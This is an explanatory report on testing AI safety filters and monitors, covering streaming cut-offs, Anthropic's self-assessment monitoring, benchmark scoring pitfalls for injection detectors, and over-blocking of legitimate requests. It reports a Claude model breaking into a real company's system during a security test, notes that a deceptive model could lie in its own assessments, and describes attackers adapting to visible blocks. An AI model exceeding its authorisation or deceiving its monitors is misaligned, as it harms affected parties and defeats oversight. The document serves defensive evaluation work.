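Most chat applications stream responses, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. The provider can hold the text back until an output filter has checked all of it, but at 50 tokens a second, a 400-token response would leave the user looking at an empty screen for eight seconds. The provider can instead check the text as it goes out and cut it off partway, but the user may already have read the beginning. A compromise is to hold back only the latest sentence or two.

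Anthropic's first output classifier estimated, after every token, how likely the complete response was to be harmful, and stopped the stream when the estimate passed a threshold. The surrounding software has to cut off the output just as promptly. During the bounty programme, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens (roughly a hundred words) through after the classifier had correctly flagged the responses, so one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

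According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier intervenes, the application receives the partial text, and then the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal" and a category for the block. The request still returns HTTP code 200, so an operator who monitors only error rates will not notice guard blocks. The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text without that stop reason, so a developer can distinguish the two in the logs.

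The partial text is already on the user's screen, so the application has to remove it to leave only a denial. The blocked turn is also in the conversation history, which the application sends back to the model with each new message. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase that turn, or clear the history, because the classifiers will otherwise keep refusing.

Removing text from the screen does not help if someone has already read or copied it. A partial response may give an attacker everything they wanted if it begins with a password, though half of a long technical procedure may be of little use. Tool calls do not have this problem because the application can check the complete call before running it.

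### Checking after the response

Some checks start only after the user has received the whole response. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. Claude states whether the request may be harmful and in what way, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation.

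The method takes little extra compute because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to read everything again. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added compute at under 2% and says users do not see the assessments.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so misuse that both miss does not lower Claude's score. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned the task from a more capable model's assessments, so it may share that model's blind spots.

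As with the shop's emails, most flags would be false alarms because harmful items are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only about 7% of the flags would be correct. Blocking on that basis would be hard to justify, but the flags become more informative when the provider groups them by account. If false flags were independent, an innocent user with twenty conversations would have less than a one in 700,000 chance of collecting five. But they aren't independent, because the same user often asks about the same subject. A security researcher who asks about malware every day might collect five in a morning, so someone still has to read the conversations.

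By the time the system assesses a response, the user already has it, and the provider cannot take it back. The provider can still close an account or retrain a filter that missed the misuse. According to 凤凰网, the system groups flags by organisation every night and sends the worst cases to a safety team. In September 2026 this exposed a group using Claude Code to automate scams.

Anthropic tested using self-assessment to block attacks in real time, 凤凰网 reports, but it reduced attack success only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could tell which attempts had triggered it and try something different. The same detector may be more useful as a silent check that blocks nothing, because it gives adaptive attackers no such feedback.

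Self-assessment is less suited to detecting that the model itself has gone wrong. It has recorded agents taking actions their users had not authorised, but a model that deceives people in its responses could also deceive them in its assessments. The assessment may also be unreliable after an injection, because the model has just read the attack string and may still be following it.

Later review can also find a problem months after it happens. In August 2026, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real company's system during a security test in January. An earlier search had missed the transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This turned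 up no other cases as serious.

### Damage that looks ordinary

Many compromised responses contain nothing that a filter could recognise. Suppose the instruction in the white paragraph had been to describe the sender's complaint as a confirmed lost parcel that qualifies for a refund. The resulting draft would look like dozens of legitimate ones, with no marker string, suspicious link or forbidden topic, and it would go to the right customer. To find the error, the filter would need the courier's records. An attack can also work by omission, for example by keeping one complaint out of a summary, and a filter that reads only the summary cannot detect what is missing.

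Some compromised responses involve no attack string. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from the injection of false data, such as an attacker's payment details. An agent that copies a fraudulent account number from an invoice into a payment form has done what its user asked. A classifier that checks for signs of manipulation would probably miss that payment, but a list of approved payees would stop it.

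The other difficulty is timing, because an agent may call a dozen tools before it writes anything to the user. A filter whose only output check is on the final message, like Uber's, may run after the order history has already leaked. If that message says the morning's drafts are ready, it is true and harmless, and the filter should pass it.

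## How is a filter layer tested, and what can its score hide?

Before buying a filter, the shop can test it on its own emails, with attacks planted in some of them. The shop should set the threshold before the test, then count the attacks that get through and the legitimate emails that the filter blocks. It should also run the whole assistant with and without the filter, to compare how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the assistant finishes. Many published scores come from tests that skip one of these steps, and skipping any of them can make a poor filter look good.

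### Test items from the intended use

Filters work best on text that resembles their training data, so a filter's score on one benchmark does not reliably predict its score on another. Liu found that PIGuard detected 95% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Scores differed even between two benchmarks made of agents' tool outputs. Prismor detected 72% of attacks in AgentDojo and 15% in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, while Sheltron detected 20% in AgentDojo and 95% in τ-bench.

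PIGuard probably owes its 95% score on BIPIA to its training data, which included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The score covers only attacks that Liu did not find in that data, but these came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of email and table, so they were hardly a new test. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in another benchmark, InjecAgent, as short prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's attacks inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52% of the outputs containing attacks it had been trained on and 56% of those containing other attacks. Testers therefore need both attack strings and surrounding text that the filter has not been trained on.

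Liu's method of building test items would suit the shop. AgentDojo comes with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without any attack or language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. Searching for the attack string would have missed some injected outputs, because the software re-wraps long lines.

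The test also needs enough harmless items to measure the false-positive rate precisely. If the filter blocks 3 of 300 legitimate emails, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. For a shop that receives 9,900 legitimate emails a month, that means about 20 to 290 blocked emails.

### One threshold, fixed in advance

Suppose a vendor tests a filter on chat messages and on emails, with the same number of items in each set, and wants to report its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The rates are invented:

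| Threshold | Chat attacks detected | Harmless chat messages blocked | Email attacks detected | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% | 1.0% | 95% | 12.0% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 0.2% | 76% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.1% | 70% | 1.0% |

If the vendor sets the filter's threshold to 0.3 for chat and 0.8 for email, it can report an average detection rate of 81%. With a single threshold of 0.7, the same filter has the same average false-positive rate but an average detection rate of only 71%. The vendor gained ten points by choosing a threshold for each dataset after seeing the results.

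An operator can reasonably use different thresholds at different gates, because the software knows whether an item is a user's message or an email. But the operator should choose each threshold on one batch of traffic and measure the errors on another. Otherwise, the errors are measured on traffic whose quirks the threshold already fits. Liu chose thresholds and measured errors on the same harmless items, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

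*Confidently Wrong* shows what can happen to a threshold that stays put. It sets each detector's threshold to block 1% of 399 harmless prompts, so about four prompts decide it, and then applies the same threshold to other datasets:

| Detector | Direct injections missed | Behaviour-changing injections in documents missed | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless documents blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 13.6% | 39.7% |
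| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 53.2% | 69.3% | 1.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 83.7% | 96.7% | 8.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31.2% | 80.5% | 8.1% | 0.1% |

The judge missed four-fifths of the behaviour-changing injections because its threshold was too high for documents. It could still tell them from harmless documents fairly well, since a random injection scored higher than a random harmless document 91% of the time (a measure called AUC, where 50% is chance). A tester who chose a new threshold would therefore report a far better detection rate than an operator who kept the old one would get. Moving the threshold would not have fixed ProtectAI v2, because its AUC on the same documents was 42%, which is worse than chance.

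A judge that only answers yes or no has no numerical threshold, but changing its instructions has a similar effect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested four wordings on the same model. With one, the model detected 11% of indirect injections and had a 1.4% false positive rate. With another, it detected 93% and had an 18.9% false positive rate, but it also blocked 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. A judge's published score is therefore hard to interpret without the exact instructions it was given.

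### Gate AI's sixteen benchmarks

Goehausen and Sousa (2026) say in *Gate AI* that vendors often tune a detector's threshold separately for each dataset or do not disclose it. They tested a detector called Gate on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks, using one threshold for all of them. They both work for Gate's vendor and rank Gate against its competitors, so they had a reason to favour it, but they report enough detail to show how much the threshold matters.

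Their main measure is F1, which combines the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of blocked items that really are attacks:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On BIPIA, Gate's F1 was 80.2% at the common threshold. With a threshold chosen for that dataset, it rose to 91.9%, above the best competitor's 88.0%. This is a real example of the vendor's trick in the invented table, although the paper reports both figures.

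F1 also depends on how many of the test items are attacks. In Gate's test, roughly 73% were, so a filter that blocked everything would have an F1 of 84%. The right-hand column applies Gate's measured rates to the shop's mailbox, where only 1% of emails carry an attack:

| Gate's threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 in the test | F1 in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for 1% false positives | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% | 65% |
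| Chosen for the highest F1 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% | 32% |

The second threshold scores better in the test but would do much worse in the shop, where it would block about 416 legitimate emails a month instead of 99. An operator needs the two error rates themselves, since they can be combined with any mix of traffic. Yet Goehausen and Sousa found that competitors published the false-positive rate less often than any other figure.

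A test made up mostly of harmless items can hide a detector's failure to catch attacks. *Confidently Wrong* measures how far a detector's scores are from the truth, counting a harmless item as 0 and an attack as 1. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on scams and misinformation planted in documents, the average error was 0.06 over the whole set, which looks excellent, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 items were attacks, so they had little effect on the overall average.

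Missing false-positive rates also make competitors hard to compare. When a competitor had published its rate, Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's threshold to match it. Three results for Lakera Guard, a commercial competitor, had no published rate, so they assumed 1%. Matching rates is fairer than comparing detection rates alone, but it again means choosing Gate's threshold separately for each dataset, using the same items that Gate is then scored on. They call this double-dipping and say it slightly overstates Gate's scores.

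Near-duplicates are another problem. If a benchmark contains the same attack twice with a few words changed, one copy can end up in the training data and the other in the test, so the detector gets credit for remembering it. Goehausen and Sousa looked for such pairs by splitting each text into overlapping five-character sequences. For two texts with sets of sequences A and B, the similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

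One study grouped texts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more and kept each group entirely in either the training data or the test data. It used this grouping only in a second test, as a check on the first, and its main scores come from an ordinary split. The grouping also misses paraphrases and translations, which share few sequences with the original.

Even without duplicates, a detector can learn what each dataset looks like. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, trained classifiers on a model's internal activity using 18 datasets. With an ordinary split, the AUC was 99.6%. When he held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, it fell to 91.2%. On one set of attacks, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. Eleven of the datasets consisted entirely of attacks or entirely of harmless text, so recognising the source was enough to classify text from them. A separate classifier could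 identify the source 97% of the time. But removing the most obvious of these shortcuts barely changed the AUC, so they may not explain the whole gap.

Gate's scores also come from a different version of the model than the one customers get, which has further training on the company's internal data. Goehausen and Sousa say the deployed version's results may differ. The shop would have to run its own test in any case.

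### The system without the filter

Ahmed and colleagues report a detection rate of 28.6% for their chatbot with every defence switched off, because they count every attack that did not succeed as detected, including those the model ignored. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a similar "defense success rate", which includes runs where the agent itself declined to follow the attack. These figures measure the whole protected system, but a buyer could easily mistake them for the filter's contribution.

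Measuring that contribution requires a baseline. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) defines a defence's effect as the change in attack success rate (ASR):

Δ = ASR with the defence − ASR without it

If attacks succeed 12% of the time without a filter and 10% with it, the filter lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points, but the vendor can truthfully advertise that 90% of attacks fail.

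The tester also needs to run ordinary tasks, because a low attack success rate may only mean that the assistant no longer does much. In AgentDojo's original results, which *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites, a detector's false positives cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the benchmark's results on 76 of its tasks and compares the detector with a different defence, in which a model reads the user's task and removes the tools it won't need:

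| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.1% |
| Prompt-injection classifier | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Removing unneeded tools | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The two defences stop attacks about equally well, since the 95% interval for tool removal runs from 4.0% to 9.3%. Only the last column shows that the classifier reduced the assistant's useful work by more than a third.

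Liu replayed tool calls instead of running the assistant. This takes less compute but is less accurate, because a live agent might find a way around a block, either to finish its task or to carry out the attack.

### Unit 42's comparison of commercial platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters built into three large cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers find the built-in filters inadequate. The team finished its tests before March 10, 2025, and the platforms have had well over a year to change. The team didn't name the platforms, so customers can't use the results to choose one.

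The researchers used the same language model on every platform and turned on all the safety filters at their strictest settings. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks, which they chose from a public benchmark because people had previously judged them successful.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked by input filter (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter (of 1,000) | Harmless prompts whose response the output filter blocked |
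|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) | 0 |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| 3 | 114 (93%) | 131 (13.1%) | 0 |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but wrongly blocked 125 more prompts. Ranked by detection rate alone, it would have come first. However, one platform's strictest setting may be much stricter than another's, and Platform 3 might have matched Platform 2 on a milder setting.

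Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were maths questions, 25 were requests to review code, six were factual questions and five concerned images. Its false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on how many maths questions the researchers included. Every prompt that the other two input filters wrongly blocked was a code review, so a software company might have more trouble with these filters than the totals suggest. Unit 42 also re-examined the two responses that Platform 2's output filter had blocked, but it mentions only one, which it says really was harmful.

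Most of the jailbreaks that the input filters missed used role-play: 42 of 51 on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and 7 of 9 on Platform 3. The total of 51 for Platform 1 is inconsistent with the filter blocking 65 of 123 prompts, which would leave 58 misses. According to Unit 42, five of Platform 1's misses led to harmful responses, and none did on the other two platforms.

To test the output filters separately, the researchers turned the input filters off. The model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks by itself, which left 14 harmful responses for the output filter to catch:

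| Platform | Refused by the model | Blocked by the output filter | Harmful responses delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 109 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 109 | 8 | 6 |

(Elsewhere the post gives the output filters only two, one and zero blocks. The figures in this table add up to 123 for every platform, so they are probably the better ones.)

Unit 42 credits Platform 1 with a "total filtering" of 118 malicious prompts, but the model itself refused 109 of those and would have done so without a filter. Platform 1's output filter stopped nine of the 14 prompts where it could make a difference. Platform 2's stopped 13, but the comparison is rough with so few prompts.

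### Who produced the refusal?

A tester can easily separate guard blocks from model refusals because a guard block always returns the same message. In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues did this in *0%, 45%, or 99%* for WildGuard, a guard model that reads only text. They placed it in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two models that accept text and images, and sent encoded harmful requests in batches of 100. They counted guard blocks by searching for the exact message and used another AI model to recognise the main model's refusals. No request can be counted as both, because the main model never receives a request that the guard has blocked.

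In one run on InternVL3-8B, WildGuard blocked 28 requests and the model refused another 34. If G is the number of guard blocks and M the number of model refusals, the guard's share is

G / (G + M) = 28 / (28 + 34) = 28 / 62 ≈ 45%

A report that the "protected system refused 62 of 100 attacks" would be correct, but the model did more of the refusing than the filter did. The share changed dramatically with the text that WildGuard received:

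| What WildGuard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can create the first two situations. The third can occur only in a test, where the researchers know what the encoded request means and can pass that meaning to the guard. A deployed filter never has this information.

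The share measures who refused, not how much harm the guard prevented. In the worked example, encoded requests succeeded 57% of the time without WildGuard and 48% with it. The guard blocked 28 requests, but the success rate fell by only nine points, a difference that could be chance, so most of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway. Across both models and two encodings, the success rate fell by 9 to 20 points, compared with 38 to 59 points when the guard received the plain requests.

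(The 62 refusals and 48 successes add up to more than 100 because separate AI judges counted harm and model refusals, and sometimes both claimed the same response. The count of guard blocks doesn't depend on either judge.)

A tester could easily pass the plain request to the guard by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores the plain request next to the attack without marking which is which. They found no published score that this mistake had inflated, but they saw the effect in their own experiments. A defence called ECSO appeared to cut attack success on one Gemini model by 63 points, but the reduction was only three points when ECSO received only what the attacker had sent.

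ECSO asks the main model whether its own response is harmful and, if so, has it write a new one. Giving ECSO the plain request helped mostly at the rewriting step, because the model was then answering an openly harmful request of a kind it refuses. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the plain request would mainly help the harm check, but giving it to that step alone made no significant difference, so ECSO had not become better at spotting the attack. Testers can avoid misattributing an improvement in this way by logging the exact text that each component receives.

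### Requests that arrive as images

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests without any encoding, first as ordinary text and then as a picture of the same words. They repeated this with ordinary harmless requests. The table shows how many of each 100 the guard models blocked:

| Guard model | Harmful, as text | Harmful, as image | Harmless, as text | Harmless, as image |
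|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (multimodal) | 99 | 99 | 14 | 11 |

The two text-only guards never received the images. The test software replaced each image with the same short placeholder, so the guards had no way to distinguish harmful images from harmless ones. As a result, both had a false-positive rate of 0% on images, which would look perfect in a test that used only harmless images. If a guard blocks the same share of harmful and harmless items, its decisions don't help tell them apart, whether that share is 0% or 100%.

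The damage from this gap depends on the main model. Qwen3-VL-8B refused most of the requests by itself, so only 6% of the image attacks succeeded without a guard. On Pixtral-12B, 60% succeeded without a guard, and 59% and 61% succeeded with the text-only guards. GuardReasoner-VL cut that rate to 2%.

On InternVL3-8B, the system refused all 100 image requests with GuardReasoner-VL, a multimodal guard, and 91 with a text-only guard. These totals almost hid the difference between the guards. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only guard produced none of the 91, which all came from the model itself. If the operator later switched to a more compliant model, the system with the text-only guard would lose nearly all its protection, and the operator could not have predicted this from its old score.

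The multimodal guard closes the gap, but it also blocked 81 of 100 harmless image requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that any attack success rate is misleading without the refusal rate for harmless requests. In their tests on Gemini models, the setup with the lowest attack success refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests.

### What a filter adds to other defences

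Since most operators combine a filter with other measures, they also need to know what it contributes on top of them. Ahmed and colleagues tested every combination of three layers on a customer-support chatbot that looks up documents. The first is the input filter described earlier. The second labels each part of the model's context by source and tells the model that the operator's instructions take priority, and it also scans retrieved documents for known attack wording. The third checks the response for leaked instructions, harmful content or a change of persona. The results are averages over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B:

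| Layers in use | Attack success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Input filter | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source labels | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output filter | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input filter and source labels | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input and output filters | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Source labels and output filter | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

On its own, the input filter lowers attack success by 27 points, but it lowers it by only 11 when added to the other two layers. An operator should use the figure that matches its existing system. The 11-point reduction is still valuable because it halves the number of attacks that get past the other layers. About a third of the attacks in the dataset were in retrieved documents, which the input filter never checks, so it lowered success only among the rest.

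Ahmed and colleagues say that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones. Their own table contradicts this. Separately, the layers lower attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 points, which adds up to 79.6, while together they lower it by 60.1. A weaker claim does hold. If each layer let through the same fraction of attacks in combination as it does alone, the expected success rate would be

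71.4% × (44.2 / 71.4) × (51.8 / 71.4) × (38.6 / 71.4) ≈ 17.3%

The measured rate was 11.3%, so the layers cover one another's gaps somewhat better than independent ones would.

The false-positive rates are harder to believe. The chatbot wrongly blocked 4.8% of harmless questions with all three layers in use and 5.1% with the input filter alone, although the later layers can't restore a question that the input filter has rejected. The difference is less than one question in a test set of 224, so it may be a minor error. Ahmed and colleagues explain the low rate with all three layers by saying that the source labels leave fewer attacks for the output filter to handle, but they measured false positives on harmless questions, which contain no attacks. Adding the input filter to the other two layers lowered the rate from 7.4% to 4.8%, a drop of about six questions that needs a better explanation.

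They also compare their system with NeMo Guardrails, which had a 35.1% attack success rate and an 8.4% false positive rate. The comparison favours their system because they trained its classifier and set its thresholds on data from the same sources as the test, but ran NeMo Guardrails on its default settings. They had also paraphrased each attack twice to enlarge the dataset. If versions of the same attack ended up in both the training and test data, the classifier had already seen close variants of some test attacks.

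## How often does it block legitimate work?

Attacks were rare, so most of the emails that the shop's gate blocked were harmless. In many applications, attacks are much rarer than one item in 100. Suppose an application receives one million requests, including 100 attacks, and its filter has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The filter blocks 95 attacks and 1% of the other 999,900 requests, or 9,999, so fewer than one in 100 of its blocks is correct.

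If p is the share of items that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then the share of blocks that are correct is

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

A better detection rate would barely reduce the share of blocks that are wrong. Even if the filter caught all 100 attacks, that share would still be 99%. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. That standard is also hard to verify, because a tester would have to run about 31,600 harmless items through the filter without a single false block to be 95% confident that it was met.

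Shire and Kim (2026) calculated the same effect in *PIDS-Bench* for a detector they had trained. It was a version of DeBERTa, a small language model that many guard models build on, and its F1 on ordinary test data was above 98%. If one item in ten were an attack, 89% of the detector's blocks would be correct, but that share would fall to 7% if only one item in 1,000 were an attack.

### Many checks in one task

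An agent may call dozens of tools during one task, which gives the filter many more chances to stop it wrongly than the ten emails in the shop's example. If each of n checks has the same independent false-positive rate F, then

P(at least one false block) = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

If a filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate inputs and checks each run 50 times, it interrupts about 39% of legitimate runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the errors are independent. At a 0.1% error rate, it would interrupt about 5%.

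Real checks aren't independent. A guard model normally gives the same text the same score, so if a tool's routine confirmation triggers it, the filter will stop every task that uses the tool, and retrying won't help. If each run has 50 checks with a 1% false-block rate, the share of interrupted runs could range from 1%, if all the false blocks fall in the same runs, to 50%, if no run has more than one.

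Liu's replay of AgentDojo shows how far the formula can be off. It produced 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task:

| Detector | Harmless outputs blocked | Tasks stopped, according to the formula | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

The formula overstates the damage partly because tasks differ in length, and a long task with several false blocks still counts only once. But all three detectors screened the same tasks, and Prompt Guard 1 blocked slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but stopped far fewer tasks, so its errors must have fallen in the same task more often.

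Rates this high are avoidable. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model blocked 0.6% of the outputs and would have stopped 2.1% of the tasks. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on agent-style text, blocked none of those outputs and only 0.7% of the outputs in τ-bench. A buyer could not have predicted a detector's rate on tool outputs from its rate on ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2, for example, blocked just 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 67% of τ-bench's tool outputs. However, detectors that blocked too much on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. An operator can easily measure this with its own tools, because the test needs no attacks.

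Formatting causes some of the false positives. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it detected about as many attacks as before. The detector Sheltron accepts a label for the kind of text it receives, and labelling τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

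### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

A filter may block a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in their code because it contains the word "ignore". Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that ProtectAI v2 gave that word so much weight that it classified the question as an attack. They built the NotInject dataset to measure this kind of over-defence.

First they counted the words in a collection of attacks and a collection of harmless requests, and ranked the words in each from most to least frequent. For each word w they calculated

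Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless collection and R_m its rank among the attacks. A word that ranked 4,000th in harmless requests and 50th in attacks would have a difference of 3,950, which would make it a strong candidate. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. This left 113 trigger words.

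In 2024, Li and Liu tested four open guard models on 339 harmless sentences containing trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote the sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, and Li and Liu checked by hand that all of them were safe. ProtectAI v2 let through 57% of the sentences, Fmops and Deepset each let through between 5% and 6%, and the first Prompt Guard let through less than 1%.

Li and Liu compare these scores with the 50% that random guessing would achieve, which is a poor baseline because every sentence is harmless and a filter that blocked nothing would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scored 99.7% but detected only 28% of the attacks in the accompanying test.

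### Retraining on harmless examples

Li and Liu's remedy starts with a guard model trained in the usual way. They give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flags shows a bias learned from its training data. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of the flagged tokens. Li and Liu add these texts to the training data and retrain the model from scratch to produce InjecGuard.

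| Training | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With added attacks in 17 formats, such as emails and tables | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With the added attacks and the remedy | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The added attacks raised the detection rate but made over-defence worse. The remedy then brought over-defence below its original level. Retraining from scratch was important, because the existing model let through only 68.1% of NotInject when Li and Liu just continued training it on the new texts. Even the final model blocked about 14% of the harmless text from other benchmarks, which is far too much for most live applications.

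*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, renamed the model from InjecGuard to PIGuard. Liu found that the two gave identical scores to every input, so results for one should apply to the other. The 2024 paper reports a 30.8% improvement over the best open competitor. This is the relative increase in average accuracy, which rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 percentage points.

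Although Li and Liu did not train on NotInject itself, the same language model wrote both the remedy's training texts and NotInject's test sentences, using the same one-, two- and three-word patterns. A good score may therefore not carry over to text that people write.

### Newer guard models on the same test

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran several guard models on the NotInject sentences with three trigger words, then removed those words and ran them again:

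| Guard model | Blocked with trigger words | Blocked without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Prompt Guard blocks far less legitimate work than it did in its first version, which blocked 99% of the dataset. Some of the improvement probably comes from flagging fewer prompts of every kind, including attacks, since Prompt Guard 2 detected only 37% of ordinary attacks in Shire and Kim's tests.

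Li and colleagues treat the effect of removing the words as evidence that surface patterns drive the blocks. This explanation fits Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2 well. But without the words, Fmops and Deepset still blocked most of the sentences and Lakera Guard blocked nearly half, so something else in the text must also trigger blocks. Lakera Guard's result is also odd because Li and Liu found in 2024 that it blocked only 12% of the full dataset. The harder sentences may explain part of the increase, but the service or its settings have probably changed too.

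Some recent models do almost perfectly on NotInject without being good at finding attacks. In Wu and Maslowski's comparison, which took its harmless prompts from this dataset, the judge that ran on Phi passed nearly all of them but missed most of the attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports no false positives for its own LLaDA-Guard, whereas WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian blocked more sentences as the number of trigger words rose. All four look for harmful content instead of injections, so LLaDA-Guard's perfect score does not show that it could recognise an injection. The dataset has also been public since 2024, so developers may have trained newer models on it.

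Training the main model to resist injections can also make the model itself refuse legitimate requests. Li and colleagues gave pairs of harmless exam questions to a version of Llama 3 trained with a defence called StruQ. It refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, apparently because attacks in the training data tended to come late in the prompt.

### Harmless requests from public collections

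Shire and Kim tested whether extra harmless examples help with text from elsewhere. They wrote 600 harmless prompts that resemble attacks and took another 872 from three public collections of chats and instructions, choosing prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. They then trained two detectors with and without 419 extra harmless lookalikes, written in the style of their own 600. The table shows how many of the test prompts each detector blocked:

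| Detector | Written for the test, before | Written for the test, after | Public collections, before | Public collections, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra training almost eliminated false blocks on the kind of text the researchers wrote but did little to reduce them on other text. Training on 419 examples worked no better on the public prompts than training on 100. Examples from public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test that.

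They also tried every threshold. To keep F1 at 95% or above, the DeBERTa detector had to block at least 23% of the public prompts on average. In one training run, it scored 32% of all the harmless lookalikes at 0.9 or higher, so raising the threshold slightly would not have unblocked them. Sentence structure mattered as well as vocabulary. The detector blocked 59% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as assigning the model a role or telling it to run a script, compared with 25% of the others.

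A simple list of suspicious patterns caught 3.5% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's ordinary test data but blocked 23% of the harmless lookalikes.

### Harmless requests in context

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put trigger words into requests that suit a particular application. For example, a traveller might ask for flights on a given day, then add a preference using a linking phrase that sounds like the start of an attack. They generated harmless requests and real attacks for six assistants, covering shopping, travel, films, shares, Covid and Python programming.

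| Guard model | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 27–82% | 15–31% |
| First Prompt Guard | 24–100% | 0% |
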